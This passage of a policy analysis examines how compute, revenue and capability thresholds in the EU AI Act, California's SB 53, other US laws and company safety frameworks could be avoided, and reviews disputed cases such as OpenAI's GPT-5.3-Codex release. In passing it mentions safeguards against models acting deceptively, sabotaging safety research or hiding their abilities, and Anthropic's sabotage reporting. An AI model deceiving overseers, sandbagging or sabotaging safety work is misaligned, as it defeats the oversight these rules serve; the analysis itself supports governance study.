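Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. France asked for an update in January 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Germany joined France in pushing for a higher threshold, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that both governments wanted to ease the burden on local companies. Some experts without that interest, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision.

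*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in US state laws on frontier models. It argued that the current threshold covers models less capable than lawmakers had intended. The change would free some well-known models from the presumption, including Llama 3.1 405B and almost certainly Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 136 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, nine times as many as Llama 3.1.

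The Commission has been slow to revise the compute threshold. An internal note in February 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities but postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

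Postponing the other criteria matters because, if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 without another way to identify dangerous models, it would depend entirely on designation for models between 10^25 and 10^26. Asking for a higher threshold is lobbying rather than gaming, but a higher threshold would leave more room for distillation and long answers to produce capable models that the presumption misses.

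### Looking for bunching below 10^25

A developer planning to train a model just above the threshold could use slightly less compute to stay under it, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under an export limit. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has argued that the threshold encourages providers to do this without making their models less dangerous. Heim argued, as described in the first section, that a developer who cuts compute gets a less capable model.

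Which of them is right depends on the size of the cut. By the relationship that Pistillo and Villalobos used for fine-tuning, cutting a model's training compute from 1.05 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP raises its prediction error by roughly 0.7 percent, too little to notice. Cutting it from 4 × 10^25 to 10^25 raises the error by about 23 percent, a serious loss for a company competing with the leaders. Staying just under the threshold therefore makes sense only for models planned slightly above it, and developers of the largest models have little reason to try.

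Epoch AI's counts do not show whether any developer has deliberately stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI names two models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Yi Lightning, from China's 01.AI. Two models are too few to form a cluster, and Llama 3 70B is a poor example of avoidance. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, and Meta released it in April 2024, before the Act became law. Three months later, Meta released the 405-billion-parameter version, which was far above the threshold.

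A proper test would need accurate figures for many models, and developers often don't publish them. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is good enough for a rough count, but it can't distinguish 9.5 × 10^24 from 1.05 × 10^25, because the two models would score almost the same. It could also overestimate the compute used to train an efficient model. Even the providers' own estimates may be off by 30 percent, which is enough to make some models in a cluster just below the threshold appear to be above it.

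The sample is also small. Kleven and Waseem studied bunching with a whole country's tax records, whereas only a few dozen models were anywhere near 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Developers also tend to plan training around the chips they have and a convenient number of parameters, which can produce clusters unrelated to the law.

The Commission receives notifications only for models above the threshold, so its records might reveal a gap just above 10^25 FLOP but can't show a pile-up below it. To look for one, the Commission could ask the provider of every general-purpose model above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training-compute estimate and the assumptions behind it. This would add a short form for companies that have already done the calculation, and would give the Commission a list of models to consider for designation.

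## Compute and revenue tests in US frontier AI laws

The EU presumes systemic risk from training compute alone. American frontier AI laws set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and reserve most of their duties for developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. A developer can therefore avoid these heavier duties by staying below either threshold.

### The 10^26 line before SB 53

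The figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model was that large at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the threshold at 10^23, which was low enough to include the protein model ESM3. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

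California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, used the same 10^26 threshold but attached much heavier duties to it. The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before training and assess the model's risks before release, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Critics objected that computing gets cheaper every year, so the bill would eventually cover ordinary companies. Legislators responded by adding a second test, which required that training also cost more than $100 million. At the estimated price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, the two tests started out almost equal. If the price of computing then halved, a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for $100 million without meeting the cost test. The cost test would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold automatically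 as prices fell, regardless of how dangerous models of a given size had become. The bill also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened the working group that wrote the California report on frontier AI.

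### What SB 53 asks of each tier

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), sets out the law's two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

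| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when deploying a new frontier model | Yes: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Yes, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
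| Report serious safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |

The lower tier's report is closer to a product description than a risk assessment. Only a large frontier developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer also has to explain how it considers those assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The law lets the developer choose the standards.

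"Deploying" means making the model available to someone else, so a developer in the lower tier that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a report, however capable the model is.

### How legislators narrowed the trigger

The revenue test was a late addition. The same committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a bill that relied on compute alone. The committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, so a developer earning $300 million would have faced the lighter duties instead of the full ones.

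The July version of the bill also let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, taking into account whether developers could tell in advance that the law would apply to them and whether outsiders could check this. The Attorney General could not add poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, without new legislation. The final law dropped this power. Instead, the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass a bill to adopt them.

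The July bill would have required a developer with even one model above 10^26 FLOP to publish a report on every new general-purpose model it released, including smaller ones. The final law, SB 53, covers only models above that threshold. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it to teach a smaller one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the July bill would have required reports on both, but SB 53 requires a report only on the larger one.

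The committee says legislators made these changes, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to answer opponents' concerns. The changes came from open negotiation over the rule, not gaming by developers. One change made the rule stricter, since the July bill had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and the final number is half that.

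### Three developers under the revenue test

Suppose three developers have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The first is a research lab that has spent $2 billion of investors' money and sold nothing. The second is a start-up that earned $400 million in 2026 and sells a single licence for $520 million in January 2027. The third is a subsidiary with $20 million in revenue, wholly owned by a retailer that earns $10 billion.

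| Developer | Status under SB 53 | How long it avoids the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | Frontier developer | Indefinitely, while annual revenue stays at $500 million or less |
| Start-up | Frontier developer throughout 2027 | Until 1 January 2028, about 11 months after the sale |
| Subsidiary | Large frontier developer | Not at all |

The revenue test's largest gap is for a well-funded lab with little revenue. Such a lab could train an even larger model, use it internally for years and never publish a framework or a risk assessment. This is realistic because investors fund AI companies long before they have anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that start-ups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That may be true of most of them, but revenue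 is a poor measure of what a well-funded lab can build.

The start-up avoids the heavier duties for a shorter time, but AI companies can release several models in 11 months. The delay is useful to developers because they know on 1 January which duties apply for the rest of the year. It also applies when revenue falls. If the start-up's revenue collapsed in 2028, it would still have the heavier duties until the end of that year.

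A company expecting revenue of $505 million could also postpone $6 million of December sales until January and stay in the lower tier for another year. This form of threshold-hugging would be difficult to repeat if the business were doubling every year.

The subsidiary's low revenue doesn't help it, because SB 53 adds the revenue of its affiliates. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, counts anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. Moving the subsidiary under a different holding company, or putting the training in one subsidiary and the sales in another, wouldn't change the total. The law also counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, so the retailer can't lower the total by arguing that some of its sales don't involve AI.

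Restructuring would help only if the retailer gave up control. It might sell 70 percent of the subsidiary to unrelated investors and keep a supply contract. The subsidiary's tier would then depend on whether the retailer still controlled it as a minority owner with a large contract, which can be hard to determine. Such a sale would cost far more than writing a safety framework, so the law alone is unlikely to motivate it.

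A new venture could avoid large frontier developer status by setting up as two companies from the start. One company trains the model and funds the work by selling shares. The other sells access to the model without paying the first any fees. The first has no revenue, and the second has not trained a frontier model, so neither is a large frontier developer as long as neither controls the other and no common owner controls both. The trainer would still have to publish the basic report, because handing the model to the seller counts as deployment.

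### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a smaller model distilled from one of these if the smaller model cost more than $5 million. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million pays for about 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the main threshold and half the EU's.

That clause dealt with a gap in the EU's guidelines, but the act's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that distilled someone else's model would usually have escaped the duties, so the clause mainly affected the cheaper models of companies that the act already covered.

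In March 2026 New York legislators narrowed their law's trigger, as California legislators had done with theirs. They removed the compute-cost test and the distillation clause and adopted definitions much like California's. Developers now have fewer conflicting rules to comply with, but neither state now covers a distilled model below 10^26 FLOP.

Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it, with the California and New York laws, as one of three enacted statutes built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three define a frontier model and a large frontier developer in broadly the same way, so the research lab would be in the lower tier in Illinois too. A developer gains little by moving between these states, but it also needs only one way around the trigger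 for all three.

### Federal bills and the argument over 10^25

Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It largely copied the states' definitions, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well as large ones. A lab with no revenue would therefore have been exempt from even the basic duties.

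The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), removed that exemption and created three tiers. It differs from SB 53 in combining revenue with spending on AI development. Anthropic published a competing proposal with a lower compute threshold, and a bill in Michigan would do without one altogether:

| Law or proposal | Compute test | Company test for the heavier duties |
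|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 FLOP | AI-related revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion |
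| Michigan House Bill 4668 | None | Spending of at least $100 million in the past year, and $5 million on one model |

Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need a safety framework and an annual independent audit. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed outside organisation. The research lab would still miss both upper tiers, because its $2 billion in spending would count only if it also earned more than $50 million. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), even developers in the lowest tier would have to publish information about risk assessments when they deployed a model, which SB 53 does not require.

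The bill would mostly close the start-up's gap. It would require both totals to be checked on the first day of every month. After the act's first year, a company that newly qualified as large would have 90 days to publish its framework. A licence sold in January could therefore bring new duties by early May instead of the following January.

The affiliate rule in the July text is weaker than California's, perhaps by accident. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. The retailer's subsidiary could then count only its own $20 million in revenue, while a similar subsidiary owned through a holding company would have to add its parent's. A court might avoid this odd result, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary"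 would remove the doubt.

Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. They would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, among other factors. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The bill would also override state laws on these subjects, so California could not set lower thresholds itself.

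Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October, a draft bill based on it leaked to the press. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as writing that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks objected again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objections that the threshold is about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

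Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in August, when he said that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Fortune, 2026). He added that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or spending. The June proposal does too. Under it, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.

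If the company tests stay in the bill, Sacks's objection is much weaker than the factor of 100 makes it seem. His "eventually" is a fair warning, though, because more companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows. For now, the lower threshold would mostly add large companies' smaller models, including many distilled ones such as the 4 × 10^25 model that SB 53 leaves out.

Unlike California's company test, Anthropic's can be met by either revenue or spending, so it would cover the research lab once the lab spent more than $1 billion on AI research within the period the law used. But it also has a weakness that California's lacks, because companies could redefine which revenue is "AI-related." A software company could add an AI assistant to its office programs at no extra charge and attribute all the revenue to the programs.

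*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticized the leaked draft, but for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. A trigger that covers more models achieves little if the assessments it requires are poor. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the June proposal and agreed that parts needed improvement, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

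### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would drop the model test and regulate large developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. It suggests a trigger such as a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing, which at the time would have covered perhaps five to ten American firms.

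They argue in part that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for danger, which the EU's experience also suggests. They add that the compute count will become harder to define. For instance, if an AI system above the threshold designs a successor that needs less compute, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor also counts as above the threshold. Different states could answer such questions differently, and developers would have a reason to favour whichever counting method kept their models just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs for little gain in safety.

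They also argue that a rule starting with individual models may not cover some risks that arise from how a company operates, such as failing to protect its algorithmic secrets or to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Regulating the company also lets the government learn about new dangers before anyone knows which property of a model to measure.

A company-level trigger would deal with developers splitting compute across models better than a per-model threshold. Suppose a developer spends $400 million on five models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each. None reaches 10^26, so SB 53 doesn't apply, even though the developer's total compute is four times that amount. A rule based on company spending would cover all five models, and making each one a little smaller would not help the developer avoid it.

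The main objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* illustrated with DeepSeek. Cheaper training makes this more likely, and the threshold would miss the developers that had found a cheaper method. It could also cover companies that have large AI budgets but pose little frontier risk, such as a carmaker developing self-driving software. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly answer these objections by limiting their proposal to frontier development and leaving room for other rules on specific models and uses.

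Developers could also use accounting choices to lower the spending that counts towards the test. A developer could record its chips as long-term investments, or attribute a data centre to serving customers when it also trains models there. The FRONTIER Act blocks the first method by counting spending whether a company treats it as an expense or an investment. The second is harder to prevent because the same chips can train models and serve customers, and outsiders would need internal records to check how much they were used for each. Partnerships between independent companies would also remain a problem, as they are under SB 53.

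Combining compute and revenue tests is a compromise, and its effect depends on whether a developer must meet both tests or just one. Requiring both, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, spares small companies and small models but lets a developer avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. Nvidia avoided the first chip export rule in the same way. A law that required only one would be harder to avoid but would cover more harmless developers. LawAI recommends using compute as an initial filter, supplementing it with exemptions, tiers and capability tests, and judging any definition partly by how well it resists circumvention. The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill, would go further and define frontier models by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding.

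### California's annual review and the evidence of avoidance

The California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on SB 53's definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the review as a response to "scope creep", because more developers will cross a fixed compute threshold over time. The department could also recommend broadening the definitions, such as by adding a spending test to cover the research lab.

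The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, advises California to treat the choice of which companies to cover as an early decision that will shape how it manages AI risk for years. The report also expects the state to need stronger outside evaluation and a response to AI systems that automate AI research. Automated research makes the choice of which companies to cover more urgent, since a developer could use a powerful model for research without selling anything. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that a newer California bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

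No publicly documented case shows a developer shrinking a model, delaying revenue or restructuring itself to avoid these laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify the incentive to stay just below a compute threshold but give no example of anyone doing so. An alleged breach of SB 53 is about whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether it tried to avoid being covered by the law.

The leading developers have little to gain from avoiding the thresholds. Their models use around 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute threshold. A company would have to give up a great deal of capability to get below that threshold, or a great deal of revenue to get below the revenue threshold. Several of these developers published safety frameworks before the law required it, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier duties begin.

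Gaming is more likely among developers with models near 10^26 FLOP or revenue near $500 million, and few developers were near either threshold when SB 53 passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that October that, according to outside analysts, only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. As more developers approach the thresholds, avoidance could remain hard to detect, because SB 53, like the EU's Act, does not require developers below the compute threshold to report their training compute, and private companies don't normally publish their revenue. The Department of Technology could ask developers near either threshold for both figures.

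## Capability tests in AI company frameworks

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework but lets them choose most of its contents. Most of these frameworks set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

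Such a framework needs one trigger for testing a model and another for strengthening the safeguards. A company that avoids triggering the tests also avoids having to strengthen its safeguards, because it won't find a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't tested.

### When a company has to test again

The earliest frameworks tied new tests to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and its algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

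| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | 2026: a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | 2023: every doubling of effective compute | 2025: any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
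| Google DeepMind | 2024: every sixfold rise, or every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2026: checks for dangerous capabilities throughout a model's life |

According to Anthropic (2026), a page on the policy's history, the company finished one round of its scheduled tests three days late in 2024. It then extended the interval between rounds to six months because frequent rounds had left its teams less time to test thoroughly.

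A compute multiple has an advantage over a calendar rule because it requires more frequent tests when progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, it quadruples in about seven and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and quadruple in less than four months, so a fourfold trigger would require tests twice as often.

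Anthropic's current policy partly makes up for this by requiring extra analyses, including one when the company releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Splitting one large upgrade into five small ones doesn't avoid this requirement, because each new model is compared with the models Anthropic has analysed, not with its last release. But the policy doesn't quantify "significantly". If only Anthropic's staff use a model, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks. A slow determination therefore delays the analysis, even if staff are already using the model.

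### Three thresholds and who applies them

| Company | Example of a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
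| Google DeepMind | A model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift", or extra help, towards severe harm with weapons such as biological ones | An internal governance body |

The first threshold comes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The second is the "High" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also has a more extreme "Critical" level. The third is Google DeepMind's wording from September 2025. The April 2026 update, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, alongside the critical ones.

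None of these thresholds is a test score, so someone has to judge what counts as significant help or a bottleneck. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called the High cybersecurity level vague and objected to its emphasis on automation, since a model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests change often. Outsiders could check a fixed score more easily, but a company could also train a model to score just below it.

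All three companies have a conflict of interest, because the people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold work for the company that wants to release it. Providers that classify their own systems under the EU AI Act have the same conflict. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, receive each risk report after its approval. They must approve it themselves only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models already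 pose similar risks.

Companies have also weakened their commitments about what they will do when a model meets a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, as Semafor describes it, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee's personal post, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that it had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

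### How California and the EU give frameworks legal weight

SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework enforceable. The developer must not make misleading statements about following it, and must publish any material change with its reasons within 30 days. California's Attorney General can sue over violations. But the developer sets its own thresholds, so a company with a strict framework is easier to sue than one with a vague framework.

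The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and send the European Commission a report on a model before releasing it. They must also choose when to run lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or how many people have access. The code therefore covers both triggers that a framework needs, although the company still chooses the values.

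Companies can limit their legal exposure by writing a separate document for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to address both SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains in force and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has separate compliance documents for SB 53. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy probably hasn't violated its legal framework, though it may have misled the public.

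### "Not a frontier model" and "experimental"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so it would not get one. After researchers complained, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model. OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to a web page of safety test results.

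Heidecke's argument is reasonable if the purpose of a report is to identify new dangers at the frontier. But whether a model needs a report then depends on what else the company has built. A model that would have needed one in January might not need one in May, because the company released a stronger model in between. The comparison is also reliable only if the company has tested the stronger model properly.

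Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and soon opened it to free users, but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. The company told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already done safety testing, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them.

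Both cases look like redefinition, because the label determined when or whether the public saw a report. Neither case shows that a company skipped the tests, and the companies' motives are unclear. The labels would matter less today under SB 53, because the duty to publish a report depends on a model's training compute, not on whether the developer considers the model to be at the frontier. However, the law excludes access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might claim this exclusion for an experimental release, but the argument would be weak if millions of ordinary users could use the model.

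### Rules revised days before a release

OpenAI published its rewritten framework on 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1 came out and the day before it released o3. The new version no longer tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk in other ways. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and noted that o3, when asked to assess the argument, recommended keeping persuasion at least as a research category. There is no evidence that OpenAI needed the change to release a model, as it had rated earlier models such as o1 as medium risk for persuasion, a level at which the old framework allowed release.

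Anthropic made a smaller change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It was about to apply for the first time its ASL-3 standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. The amendment removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people the security measures had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected publicly that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

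Anthropic said the change matched the danger because the main biological threat at this level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and the few employees able to steal a model added little to that threat. This may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because the threat analysis had improved or because it could not meet the old one. A rule that changes take effect only after the next major release would remove this doubt, but it would sometimes mean enforcing a requirement that everyone considers mistaken.

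### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken OpenAI's framework and therefore SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity, but the Midas Project found no sign of these safeguards.

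OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, and it told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

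Under OpenAI's reading, the requirement has two conditions instead of one, and a model that falls short on either is exempt, as chips were under the first American export rule. This reading also shifts the dispute to autonomy, which is harder to test than skill at finding software flaws. The complaint did not resolve the dispute, because only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53. But it shows how a framework's wording can become a legal question, and why amending the framework before a release is more convincing than publishing an interpretation on the day.

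### Acting without proof that a model has crossed

The same release is also evidence of caution. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but activated the safeguards for that level anyway, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. OpenAI had similarly strengthened safeguards and expanded testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

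On 22 May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the lighter protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This works much like a rebuttable presumption, since Anthropic had to apply the stricter protections when it was uncertain.

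Where that burden falls affects how much a company gains from good tests. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate on a set of dangerous tasks, and the measured rate can be wrong by 15 points in either direction. A company that waits for proof of a crossing adds safeguards at a measured rate of 65 percent, while one that adds them when it cannot rule out a crossing does so at 35. Worse tests, with a possible error of 25 points, would delay the first company's safeguards until 75 percent and bring the second's forward to 25.

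A company can be cautious more easily when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it used them. Its threshold for AI research is closer to the case where safeguards don't exist yet. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of that threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

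### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The current version of this threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to AI automating research, not to more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

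Anthropic narrowed the second route on 8 July 2026, so that a speed-up from AI counts only if the overall pace of progress increases. Suppose growth in effective compute would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, since threefold growth takes two years to produce a ninefold increase, but this would not count. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to detect AI improvement that feeds on itself, and that a steady pace might simply continue.

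The August risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the change. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the private version, disagreed with that presentation. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold.

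*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration, because figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. No existing test can reliably distinguish these rates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that, according to the private report, the true factor could plausibly exceed two, though the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

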